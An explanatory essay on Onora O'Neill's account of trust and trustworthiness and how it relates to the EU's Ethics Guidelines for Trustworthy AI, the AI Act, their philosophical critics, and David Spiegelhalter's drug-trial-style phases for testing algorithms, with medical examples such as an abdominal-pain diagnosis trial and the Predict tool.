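# Onora O'Neill and the debate over trustworthy AI: her influence and her critics

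## What O'Neill says about trust and trustworthiness

Onora O'Neill (born 1941) is a philosopher from Northern Ireland who has written mainly on Immanuel Kant, bioethics and trust. She served as Principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, and as President of the British Academy, and joined the House of Lords as a crossbencher, a member who sits with no party. Since the early 2000s she has argued that institutions should deserve trust and that the public should trust only those that do. She thinks people who worry about trust are usually mistaken in wanting the public to trust more.

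"Trustworthy AI" became a common phrase among governments and technology companies in the late 2010s, and the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 helped spread it. Much of this language resembles O'Neill's, though it does not always come from her. The statistician David Spiegelhalter credits her in his proposals for testing algorithms. Some philosophers think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. O'Neill developed her own argument from cases involving hospitals, schools, banks and newspapers.

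### Why "more trust" is the wrong aim

O'Neill brought the argument to a wide audience in 2002 through the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she starts from the point that nobody can get a guarantee that other people will keep their word. Auditors check a company's accounts, but then somebody has to trust the auditors, and anyone brought in to check the auditors has to be trusted too. Where people have a proof or a guarantee, they don't need trust. Trust therefore always carries a risk, and the sensible response is to place it carefully.

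At the time, journalists and sociologists cited opinion polls as evidence of a "crisis of trust". O'Neill doubts that the polls show one. People who tell a pollster that they don't trust hospital consultants still want their operations, and get cross when the hospital delays them. People who seriously mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, but most people do neither. She concedes that this test works only where there is an alternative. If nobody can opt out, carrying on as usual is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This limits the test considerably, since few people can realistically do without roads or modern medicine. But it does not make the polls better evidence, and O'Neill concludes that Britain had a culture of suspicion, which is different from a loss of trust.

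Even if the polls were right that trust had fallen, that would not necessarily be bad. In her June 2013 TED talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill calls "more trust" a "stupid aim". Her example is Bernard Madoff, the American financier who defrauded his clients of their savings. Those clients had too much trust, or placed it in the wrong man. A rise in trust is good if the people receiving it deserve it and bad if they don't, and the level of trust alone doesn't show which has happened.

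O'Neill makes the same point more formally in her 2018 article "Linking Trust to Trustworthiness", where she writes that trust is valuable when people place it in "trustworthy agents and activities" and damaging or costly when they misplace it. Her chapter "Questioning Trust" (2020) also says that trust has no value in itself and is valuable only when people place it in the trustworthy. Some of her critics reject the view of trust behind this claim.

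A person or institution can make itself trustworthy, but only other people can give it their trust. A bank that sets out to "rebuild trust" is therefore trying to rebuild something that isn't its own. O'Neill says in the talk that the bank can become trustworthy and then offer evidence of it that people can use. For example, she buys her socks from a shop that takes them back without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, since she could abuse the policy, and she counts that as very good evidence that it means what it says about its socks.

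Surveys of trust are therefore also of little use to someone deciding whom to trust, such as a patient choosing a surgeon. O'Neill observes in the 2018 article that information about attitudes helps political parties, advertisers and others who want to influence the people who hold them. However, she accepts in a note to her lecture *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019) that consumer rankings can help people place trust, provided that a representative sample of respondents has rated a standardised product, such as a kettle. Surveys of trust in "politicians" don't meet this condition because politicians aren't standardised.

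### Trusted to do what?

Asking whether people trust teachers leaves out the task. O'Neill imagines being asked whether she trusts fishmongers, and thinks it would be natural to reply, "To do what?" She might trust a certain elementary school teacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus, because she knows the teacher is a bad driver. She gives similar examples in the Reith Lectures, where she would trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack, and a bank with her current account but not her life savings. Richard Milne (2023), in the slides for his talk *AI, trust and the public*, gives the usual philosophical notation, which has three parts: A trusts B to do X. In these terms, a poll about "teachers" averages over all teachers (B) and omits the task (X).

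To decide whether to trust a particular person to do a particular thing, O'Neill says to look at whether they are competent, honest and reliable. A person can have two of these qualities and lack the third. She has friends who are competent and honest but so forgetful that she wouldn't ask them to post a letter, and others who overrate their own abilities. She hasn't yet spotted any who are competent and reliable but thoroughly dishonest, though she would probably not have noticed if she had such friends.

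Honesty has a special place in this list because a dishonest person can fake the track record that would otherwise show competence and reliability. This may be why O'Neill, in the lectures, treats deception as the real enemy of trust. She defines deception narrowly, so a passer-by who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith has made a mistake but has not deceived anyone. By misleading people deliberately, a deceiver claims an exemption from a rule that he relies on everybody else to follow. O'Neill says that deceivers do not treat other people as moral equals, which is a recognisably Kantian thought.

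She gives no formula for combining the three, and in a 2017 interview, the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she describes intelligent trust as a matter of judgement. Even good judgement can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "well-placed" trust might mean either that a person had good evidence for trusting or that the party they trusted was in fact trustworthy. Some of Madoff's clients may have had decent evidence for trusting him, even though he was defrauding them. O'Neill wants people to trust those who are in fact trustworthy, and she thinks evidence is the only means they have of trying to do so.

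Reliance involves less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the prediction that it will perform as expected, with no further attitude towards it. A traveller who relies on an alarm clock is annoyed if it stops, but it hasn't betrayed her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* says that people can rely on objects but not trust them. O'Neill uses the two words more loosely. She does separate them when she considers people who depend on a water company because they have no choice, without really trusting it. But she explains the need for trust by saying that people must be able to rely on others "acting as they say that they will". Reliance of this kind doesn't extend to an alarm clock,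 which hasn't said that it will do anything.

### Accountability by targets

O'Neill's first claim about institutions is that enforcing trustworthiness by setting standards, measuring performance and publishing the results can damage the work being monitored. These methods seem a natural choice if trustworthiness is what matters, and British governments had spent two decades applying them to schools, hospitals, universities and the police when she gave the Reith Lectures.

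Officials choose indicators that are easy to measure but only roughly reflect the quality of teaching or policing. Funding and rankings depend on these indicators, so people try to score well on them. O'Neill points out that a school has a reason to choose the examination board with the easier A-level paper, even if that board's syllabus is worse, and a hospital has a reason to favour procedures that cut its waiting list faster, whatever the medical priorities. Record-keeping also takes time away from the job, and a midwife told O'Neill that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

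She also asks to whom this system makes professionals accountable. In theory they answer to the public, who can read the league tables, but she thinks that in practice they answer to regulators, government departments and funders, whose demands sometimes conflict. The system was meant to supply evidence of trustworthiness, but the public gets numbers that partly reflect how good an institution is at producing numbers.

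O'Neill supports this claim mostly with plausible examples, and many people who have worked in a public service could add their own. Her broader evidence is weaker. She observes that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as the controls did, and concludes that the controls have failed by their own standard. This is a fair reply to any minister who promised that audit would restore public confidence, but it does not show that audit caused the mistrust. It is also in tension with her own view that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust.

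O'Neill wants to keep accountability but change its form. Her "intelligent accountability" would leave institutions some room to govern themselves, within a framework of financial and other reporting. Professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent judges with the time and experience to assess the evidence. This costs more than tracking performance in a spreadsheet. It also requires judges whom people can trust, so the problem of who checks the auditors remains, and O'Neill accepts that it has no complete answer.

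### Openness that people can use

Her second institutional claim is that greater transparency will not necessarily show people which organisations deserve their trust. Transparency removes secrecy, but she thinks the problem is deception. A doctor who keeps a patient's records confidential deceives nobody, and an organisation that publishes everything it has can still mislead. Publication may even make people less honest, as when an employer writes a bland reference because it will become public. And readers with too many documents to sort themselves must already trust whoever sorts them.

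On this view, people need to be able to trace a claim to whoever made it and find out whether that source has been truthful before. In O'Neill's words, "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." Checking a story in a second newspaper doesn't help if that paper copied it from the first. Her model for dealings between strangers is informed consent, the rule that a patient must understand and agree to a procedure before the surgeon begins. This consent can support trust, but only if patients can test for themselves whether the information they get is accurate. She admits that this is demanding, and that people who can't judge the information end up relying on an adviser, whom they then have to trust.

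The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made a similar argument in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. It called for "intelligent openness", meaning that information should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Whether information meets these standards depends on the audience. A table of trial results that a statistician can easily assess may be opaque to a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

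In a draft of *Communication and Democracy in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill cites the Royal Society's report when she argues that openness alone serves no audience well, expert or not. She lists three criteria: accessible, intelligible and assessable. The report's list also includes "usable", and O'Neill had asked for "usable evidence" of trustworthiness in her TED talk, a year after the report came out.

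In the preface to *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2021), O'Neill says that deceptive and manipulative communication needs to be accessible, intelligible and assessable as much as honest communication does. A swindler, for example, has to reach his victims in a language they understand. Intelligent openness gives an audience a chance to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable, but it doesn't make them so.

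### What she has said about AI

In her published work on digital technology, O'Neill says very little about AI. Her 2021 book is about the ethics of communication: who is speaking online, whether readers can tell, and what standards speakers ought to meet. Its index lists only page 9 for artificial intelligence, algorithms, machine learning and autonomous vehicles. That page is in a section called "Some Limits of Digital Communication", which suggests that she mentions them mainly to mark the limits of her subject.

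Her lectures and interviews from those years have much the same focus. Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative (2018) collected researchers' thoughts for a booklet on trust and technology, including AI. O'Neill's entry was a reprint of the Reith excerpts, by then sixteen years old. In July 2019 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre, hosted her public lecture *Norms for Communication and Digital Technologies* (2019). According to its abstract, the lecture was about how digital media affect public reasoning, journalism and democratic politics. Matthew Reisz's interview *Onora O'Neill* (2020) covered trustworthiness and Facebook, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's podcast *The Ethics of Communication with Dr. Onora O'Neill* (2021) covered digital content and citizenship.

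Anyone who wants O'Neill's view of trustworthy AI has to construct it from what she says about people and institutions. The most promising material is the word "activities" in her 2018 article, where she refers to trustworthy "agents *and activities*". Milne quotes a version of that sentence in his talk on AI, under the heading "Judging trustworthiness". If only agents could be trustworthy, anyone calling an AI system trustworthy would have to show that it is an agent, which is hard. But reading scans for tumours is an activity, whoever or whatever does it, and one can collect evidence on whether it goes well and how often it fails.

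However, the same abstract ends with a call for evidence of "honesty, competence and reliability". It is difficult to call an activity honest, because O'Neill's definition of deception requires an intention to mislead. The easiest way to keep all three tests is to ask whether the company that sells the scanner and the hospital that uses it are honest, and to ask about the machine only whether it is competent and reliable. That reading fits her texts well, but she does not spell it out.

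## The European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) and asked it to write ethics guidelines for AI, along with recommendations on policy and investment. Its 52 members included philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, employees of companies such as Google, IBM and Airbus, and representatives of consumers and trade unions. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018. The final guidelines, which are voluntary, came out on 8 April 2019. They followed a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

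In the final version, trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, because a system that somebody builds with good intentions can still cause harm. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group, describes the rest of the structure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) lead to seven requirements:

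- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- the system is safe and technically robust
- it protects privacy, and its operators handle data properly
- it is transparent
- it treats different groups of people fairly
- it serves the well-being of society and the environment
- somebody is accountable for it

Each requirement comes with questions for the people who develop or deploy a system.

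### Where the ideas came from

The draft does not name O'Neill, although her readers will find some of it familiar, starting with the word "trustworthy" in the title. The High-Level Expert Group on AI credits its ethical principles to AI4People, a project whose lead author, Luciano Floridi, also sat on the group. AI4People had sorted dozens of existing principles under four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine, and added explicability as a fifth. O'Neill has written about medical ethics for decades, so this would have been a natural place to cite her.

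Smuha also reports that the HLEG's first theoretical input was a statement on AI and robotics by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body of academics who advise the Commission. A representative of the European Group presented the statement at the HLEG's first meeting. The philosopher Ori Freiman tried to find out who coined the phrase "trustworthy AI" and could not. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022), he links the phrase's spread to the HLEG's draft, partly on the evidence of Google searches.

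The draft's glossary explains "trustworthy AI" but has no entry for trust. The final version adds one from a 2018 article by Keng Siau and Weiyu Wang, two researchers in information systems. They define trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. Their article's title begins "Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence", whereas O'Neill tells banks to give up trying to build trust.

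This definition seems to have had little effect on the rest of the document. The HLEG had most of its framework in place by December 2018, before its glossary defined trust, and privacy and environmental well-being don't follow from Siau and Wang's four beliefs. The guidelines therefore don't really rest on Siau and Wang either. The group collected ethical and technical demands from several sources and grouped them under the label "trustworthy".

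### Where the group and O'Neill agree

One change between the draft and the final text brings the guidelines closer to O'Neill. The draft says "Trust is a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use" AI, while the final text begins that sentence with "Trustworthiness". O'Neill insists on distinguishing the two, but the change is weak evidence of her influence. The draft's next sentence already called for AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", so the editors may only have been making the wording consistent.

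The group and O'Neill also expect trustworthiness from the same things. In the draft, trust in AI covers the technology, the laws and norms that govern it, and the way businesses and public bodies run their AI services. The glossary in the final version extends it to all the people and processes involved in a system's life. This fits the reading of O'Neill in which the company and the hospital have to be honest, while the scanner only has to work.

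The guidelines also overlap somewhat with O'Neill's views on openness. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks developers whether they have explained a product's risks in a way that users and the general public "can access and understand". It also wants independent evaluators to be able to confirm a system's accuracy. Together, these requests come close to her demand that information be accessible, intelligible and assessable.

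### Where they part

Three of Siau and Wang's four beliefs roughly match O'Neill's competence, honesty and reliability, but the fourth, benevolence, has no counterpart in her list. In her sock shop example, the returns policy is good evidence of trustworthiness whether or not the owner cares about her.

The difference over honesty matters more. Honesty is not one of the draft's ten requirements or of the final seven, although the High-Level Expert Group on AI counts protection from deception and manipulation as part of individual freedom and says that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. The closest requirement is transparency, which the draft calls "key to building and maintaining citizen's trust". O'Neill would disagree, since a transparent company can still mislead its customers.

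O'Neill also asks for a judgement about a particular party doing a particular task, whereas the guidelines offer a list. The HLEG saw this danger, warning that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and noting that a system recommending songs raises different worries from one recommending critical medical treatment. In the draft it planned tailored lists for four uses, including medical diagnosis and insurance premiums. However, the teams that design and deploy the system are the main people answering the questions, and they could satisfy some of them without changing how they work. For example, a company could answer yes to "Has an Ethical AI review board been established?" and then ignore the board, much as the schools and hospitals O'Neill describes met their targets while their work suffered. The draft also includes a question about whether the company plans an external audit, which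 leaves room for the independent judges she wants, but nothing obliges a company to bring them in.

The draft presents an ethical approach as a way to "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI", and expresses the hope that Europe can develop "a unique brand of AI". O'Neill would object that wider uptake is good only when the systems deserve it. She couldn't object merely to treating trust as a means, since she denies that trust is valuable in itself. The group could fairly answer that it wants people to take up only trustworthy systems. But the draft also lists "trust optimization towards users" among the goals that AI might serve, without mentioning whether users' trust would be justified. This goal is very close to simply seeking more trust, an aim O'Neill calls stupid.

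### "Conceptual nonsense"

The best-known attack on the guidelines came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the HLEG, in the week the final version appeared. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the text a compromise he is not proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". He calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

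Metzinger's practical reason for caring about the wording is that an untrustworthy company or government can own good, robust AI, and will then behave badly more effectively. For example, a face recognition system that never made a mistake would be very useful to a secret police force. O'Neill could accept this, since such a force would be competent and reliable without being honest.

His example is somewhat at odds with his principle, because a corporation is not a human either. He could reply that a corporation is made up of people who take its decisions, but the HLEG can say something similar about AI systems. In its glossary, the group concedes that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and explains that it means the people and processes behind a system as well as the system itself. On that reading, "trustworthy AI" is loose shorthand rather than nonsense.

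Calling an AI system "trustworthy" can still mislead. The guidelines require a system to be lawful and ethical as well as robust, so one that a government built for an unlawful purpose would fail them. But when software labeled trustworthy passes to a different owner, the public cannot learn from the label who is using it now.

Metzinger also thinks that the talk of trustworthy AI is about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations". This doesn't follow from his point about machines and needs separate evidence. The draft's language about brands and uptake is some evidence for it. Freiman reports that Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, later described its few ethicists as "nothing but a fig leaf". Their account carries a lot of weight because they were present, though they were also unhappy with the result. Smuha, who was also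 present, says that the group wanted to go beyond a list of principles so that the guidelines would not become an "empty PR-exercise", and that turning principles into practice took engineers and companies as well as philosophers. In a group that size, both accounts could be true.

Freiman examines the concept rather than the complaint about marketing. He says the objection comes from a common view in philosophy that trust depends on some human quality, such as goodwill, which machines lack. Among the critics he surveys, Margit Sutrop complains that the HLEG ignored the difference between trust and reliance. She thinks people rely on a system built for a specific task, and can trust only the individuals and institutions behind it (or perhaps a human-like AI). Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong accept talk of trust in AI as long as the "system" includes its human agents. They doubt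 that anyone can sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label, and say that people should ultimately place their trust in the democratic and political culture around the products.

Freiman worries that if people get used to calling AI systems trustworthy, they may start to hold the systems responsible when something goes wrong, and the humans who ought to answer for the harm may escape blame. This prediction needs testing. The HLEG made accountability a requirement and put "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" at the top of the draft's assessment list, which at least reminds readers that someone must be accountable. Some philosophers have proposed "reliable AI" instead, but Freiman doesn't expect policymakers to drop "trustworthy AI". He would rather have ethicists study how trust forms in a democracy and what distrust reveals about power. O'Neill, who complains of a culture of suspicion,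 might be wary of the second topic, though she would accept that some distrust is well founded.

### A hundred guidelines

The HLEG was one of many bodies writing about trust and AI in these years, and its habits were common. Karoline Reinhardt, a philosopher at Tübingen and Passau, surveyed the field in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022). She combined the samples from five earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines and added some documents that those reviews had missed, for a total of more than 120, or roughly 100 after removing duplicates. They came from governments, companies and research institutions. She read them to see how they used the word "trustworthiness", rather than starting from a definition. She says the sample leans towards texts in English and other languages written in Latin script, and that some older documents were no longer online.

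Reinhardt found that the guidelines nearly always treat trust as good and as something organisations should build, increase or maintain. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust. Most also treat trust as a means to other goals. The Australian government's framework, for instance, says that citizens will need to trust AI applications for the country to gain AI's potential economic and environmental benefits.

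Accounts of what makes AI trustworthy varied a great deal among the documents that discussed trust. Transparency came up often, but so did safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, women's economic empowerment and the good of humanity. No principle appeared in every document, and the documents rarely discuss what to do when two of these goods conflict, as transparency and privacy do. Reinhardt concludes that they stretch "trustworthiness" to cover everything their authors consider good, which makes the term hard for a developer to apply. The HLEG's seven requirements are open to the same complaint. They include environmental well-being, which is a reasonable thing to want from a company, but a patient can have good reasons to trust a scanner's reading without knowing how much electricity it used.

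Reinhardt also says that most of the guidelines leave out the uncertainty and vulnerability that trust involves. They present trust as something an organisation can produce by its own efforts, with little discussion of the person who has to give it or might later take it back. O'Neill makes similar points about guarantees and about banks that set out to "rebuild trust", but on vulnerability Reinhardt cites other philosophers.

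Reinhardt argues that transparency may reduce the need for trust, because more information reduces uncertainty, whereas the guidelines expect it to produce trust. She adds in a note that, according to O'Neill, some kinds of transparency may even spread mistrust. She also cites O'Neill on the importance of consent in the philosophy of trust, and remarks that the guidelines rarely explore it. She lists more than two dozen documents that connect trust with transparency, but only three that discuss trust's relation to consent. One of the three is the HLEG's, whose draft observes that people online "give consent without consideration", a complaint in line with O'Neill's views.

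Reinhardt's survey is one philosopher's reading of the documents, and another reader might have sorted them differently. The survey also can't show whether O'Neill influenced their authors. But if her argument had reached most of them, Reinhardt would probably have found more warnings about misplaced trust.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Freiman notes that by 2022 the United States, China and the European Union were all using the idea of trustworthy AI in laws or policies. The EU's version became the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves most other systems alone. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which were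 originally due in August 2026.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, cite the guidelines by name. Recital 27 repeats the seven requirements and describes them as non-binding principles that help make AI trustworthy. Several correspond to legal duties for high-risk systems, which cover data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The Act mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes. It also keeps the draft's interest in uptake, since its first article lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes.

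Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford criticised this approach while the Act was still a proposal. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, they argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, so that an AI system counts as trustworthy if its risks are low enough for regulators to accept. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple. They doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust in this way, and warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

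The mismatch they describe is what O'Neill means by misplaced trust, and her question "To do what?" helps show why acceptable risk is not enough. Regulators decide whether society can tolerate a type of system, given its benefits and safeguards, but a job applicant wants to know whether this employer's software will read her application properly. The risk may be acceptable overall even if the software is bad at reading applications like hers, and the employer may know this and say nothing.

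In the Act's defence, no law could settle that question for every applicant, and removing the worst systems from the market at least makes misplaced trust less harmful. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and show that they comply, which could become the kind of evidence O'Neill wants. But many of these providers may assess their own compliance. The applicant then has to trust the company's account of its product, unless somebody independent has tested it.

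## David Spiegelhalter's tests for algorithms

David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, has proposed a way to run independent tests of this kind, and he credits O'Neill with the aim behind it. In December 2018, while President of the Royal Statistical Society, he gave an invited talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In his slides, *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), he cites her view that organisations should demonstrate trustworthiness rather than try to "increase trust". He also credits her with the point that disclosure is not enough, and lists the parts of intelligent openness. He repeated the argument in a Harvard Data Science Review article, *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020).

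O'Neill gave Spiegelhalter a reason to test algorithms, but the methods in his four phases of testing come from medicine and statistics. On the slides, he lists the phases alongside the stages of a drug trial and cites a 1994 medical informatics article. TWIML's podcast page *Making Algorithms Trustworthy with David Spiegelhalter* (2018) overstates her influence when it also traces the phases to her.

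In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter adds a distinction that O'Neill doesn't make, between claims people make about an algorithm and claims the algorithm produces. One of his examples is HART, a British tool for estimating whether someone will reoffend. "This man is at high risk" is a claim by the tool, while "HART is accurate and fair" is a claim about it, and critics strongly contest claims of that second kind. All three of O'Neill's tests apply to claims about HART, since people make them. For the tool's own output, it is enough to ask how often it is right and how well its stated confidence matches the results.

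### Four phases

Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of testing for algorithms, modelled on those for new drugs. Drug companies first check that a drug is safe, then look for signs that it works in selected patients, compare it with existing treatment in randomised trials, and watch for side effects once it is on sale. For algorithms, the equivalent phases are digital testing on stored cases, laboratory comparison with humans, field trials, and monitoring in routine use.

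Spiegelhalter illustrates digital testing by predicting which Titanic passengers survived, using details such as their title, ticket class and fare. He split 1,309 passengers at random, trained several algorithms on 70% of them and tested the algorithms on the rest. A simple decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions about each passenger, got 80.6% of the test cases right, and a neural network got 79.4%. That is a difference of roughly five passengers in a test set of about 390. He then drew thousands of new samples from the test set and ranked the algorithms on each to see how much the ranking depended on luck. He used these results to give the simple tree a 63% probability of being the best.

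Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident an algorithm is. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, counted as 1 for survival and 0 for death, so lower is better. If an algorithm gives a passenger a 90% chance of surviving, it scores 0.01 if he lives and 0.81 if he dies. A more complicated tree, fitted too closely to the training data, matched the simple tree's accuracy of 80.6% but had a worse Brier score (0.150 against 0.139). Spiegelhalter also checks whether the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of passengers given a 60% chance survived. When they are, he says, the probabilities "mean what they say" and are trustworthy. This is perhaps the closest a program's output comes to honesty in O'Neill's sense, though a badly calibrated program is mistaken rather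 than deceitful.

In the laboratory phase, judges compare the algorithm's answers with those of human experts. This can reveal as much about the experts as about the algorithm. When researchers in the 1970s evaluated Mycin, a program that advised on treating infections, the judges found more than 30% of its recommendations unacceptable, and more than 30% of the clinicians'.

Such comparisons are also easy to do badly. In June 2018 Babylon published studies of its diagnostic system. Critics in the *Lancet*, whose points Spiegelhalter summarises, objected that Babylon had selected the cases and done no statistical testing, and that one poor doctor had influenced the result, but they commended the company for doing the studies. An online critique, *Paper Review*, notes that two Babylon employees and only one independent person judged the quality of the diagnoses.

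Field trials measure what happens when people use a system. Randomising individual patients can distort the results, because a doctor may apply what they learn from the software to patients in the control group. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or whole teams, or by introducing the system at different sites in a random order.

Monitoring then has to catch problems that the trial missed. Spiegelhalter cites Ted Shortliffe, Mycin's creator, who wants developers to keep a system's medical knowledge current and to record near misses. The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a software company can change its product every month. A long trial may end after the version it tested has been replaced.

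### The abdominal pain trial

Spiegelhalter's best evidence for testing more than an algorithm's accuracy is a trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which Wellwood and colleagues published in 1992. The program was one of a family that Tim de Dombal started in Leeds. It used a method called naive Bayes, which starts from how common each disease is and adjusts the odds for each symptom, as if the symptoms were independent. According to NIHR ARC West Midlands' *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, de Dombal's original program was right 92% of the time and beat specialist surgeons, but it did far worse in Copenhagen.

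In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton compared a program of this type with doctors on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and the doctors in 65%. He concluded that such programs had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

Wellwood and colleagues tested how the program affected patients' treatment. They randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in an accident and emergency department to four groups and followed them over 29 months. Twelve worked as usual. Twelve filled in a structured form for each patient, which required an initial diagnosis. Eight used the form and the computer, and eight used both and also received regular feedback on their performance. Together the doctors saw more than 5,000 patients.

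Spiegelhalter describes the program as clumsy to use and only 64% accurate. It was right less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis, but 82% of the time when it diagnosed "non-specific" pain, which is pain with no identifiable serious cause. O'Neill's question "To do what?" applies here because the program was more reliable for one diagnosis than the other. The doctors who had the computer used it for only half of their patients, and it produced a result in time for 39%. It very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%.

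Spiegelhalter's explanation is that the forms and the computer changed the department's culture by encouraging junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. More of them correctly wrote "non-specific" at the start and sent the patient home, so fewer patients had unnecessary operations.

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, reanalysed the trial for the NHS and give a less flattering picture of the computer. Their figures cover all the patients in each group, including those with appendicitis and other serious conditions:

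| What the doctors had | Patients | Admitted | Had an operation that found nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1,610 | 43% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38% | 1.5% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 39% | 1.2% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 999 | 34% | 1.2% |

Admissions fell when doctors used the forms and fell again when they got feedback, but adding the computer to the forms made no visible difference. The drop in needless operations was small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence is weaker for surgery than for admissions. Burst appendixes were no more common in the groups with help, which is some reassurance that the doctors weren't sending home people who needed surgery.

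The trial shows that accuracy is a poor guide to a system's effects. Someone who knew only the 64% figure would probably have scrapped the whole package, and patients would have lost a benefit. But Sutton may have been right about the program. A salesman could truthfully report that hospitals using the package admitted fewer people, and the buyer would pay for a computer when a paper form would do. Liu and colleagues estimate that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective. Wellwood and colleagues could separate the effect of the forms from that of the computer only because they had included a group with forms and no computer.

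Hospitals may stop using a system even after a favourable trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced a diagnostic system on a trial basis in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after a year.

### Explanations for different readers

Spiegelhalter applies intelligent openness to Predict, an online tool for women who have had breast cancer surgery and for their doctors. It estimates a patient's chances of survival for up to 15 years and shows how further treatments might change them. Its developers based it on data from 3,700 women and checked it against three independent datasets. At the time of the talk, about 30,000 people used it each month.

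Predict offers explanations at five levels. A patient can read a short verbal summary, or look at graphs and numbers that update immediately when she selects a different treatment. Text and tables describe the methods for readers who want more detail. The fourth level gives the mathematics, which allows for the chance that a woman will die of something other than breast cancer, and the fifth gives the computer code. Publishing only the code would have been transparent but useless to most patients, which is O'Neill's complaint about mere disclosure.

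These levels mostly explain the algorithm in general. Spiegelhalter also wants explanations of particular results, such as those given by GLADYS, an older program that interviewed patients about stomach pain and added up points for and against an ulcer. In one case, pain that woke the patient at night added 3 points, and a history of less than a year subtracted 8. The total corresponded to a 68% probability of an ulcer. A doctor can see how much weight the program gave each symptom and object if it seems too much. He adds that researchers need to test explanations as well as algorithms, since an explanation can confuse or mislead.

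Spiegelhalter also asks whether a source loses credibility by admitting uncertainty. His team's research suggests that it doesn't if the source states the uncertainty confidently, because audiences expect it. On O'Neill's view, though, the source should state the uncertainty even if it loses some trust.

### Who can assess the evidence?

Most people can't do what Spiegelhalter asks of an evaluator. A patient can understand Predict's graphs, but she can't tell from them whether the survival estimates are right. The evidence for that is in the tables, mathematics and code, which few patients could check. Predict is therefore intelligible to her but not assessable, and O'Neill asks for both.

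Some people also have good reasons for distrust that a validation study won't remove. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Should more public trust in data-driven systems be the goal?* draws attention to how structural inequalities shape trust. Suppose the police have repeatedly stopped a man for no good reason. He has evidence of how they treat people like him, so he can reasonably doubt their assurances about HART even if the tool's error rates are low. O'Neill can agree that his distrust may be well placed, but her remedy is for the institution to offer him better evidence, and he has learned to doubt what the institution tells him.

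Users also have something to contribute. Spiegelhalter's team adapted a model to tell people the "age" of their heart, and 2.9 million people used the calculator in three days. Many complained, some of them obscenely. Some complained that it ignored exercise. They were right, because the medical records behind the model didn't include fitness, and the team decided to add exercise. Yet heart age calculators can still help people. In a separate trial with more than 3,000 participants, people who had used one had reduced their risk after a year by more than those who got a standard risk score.

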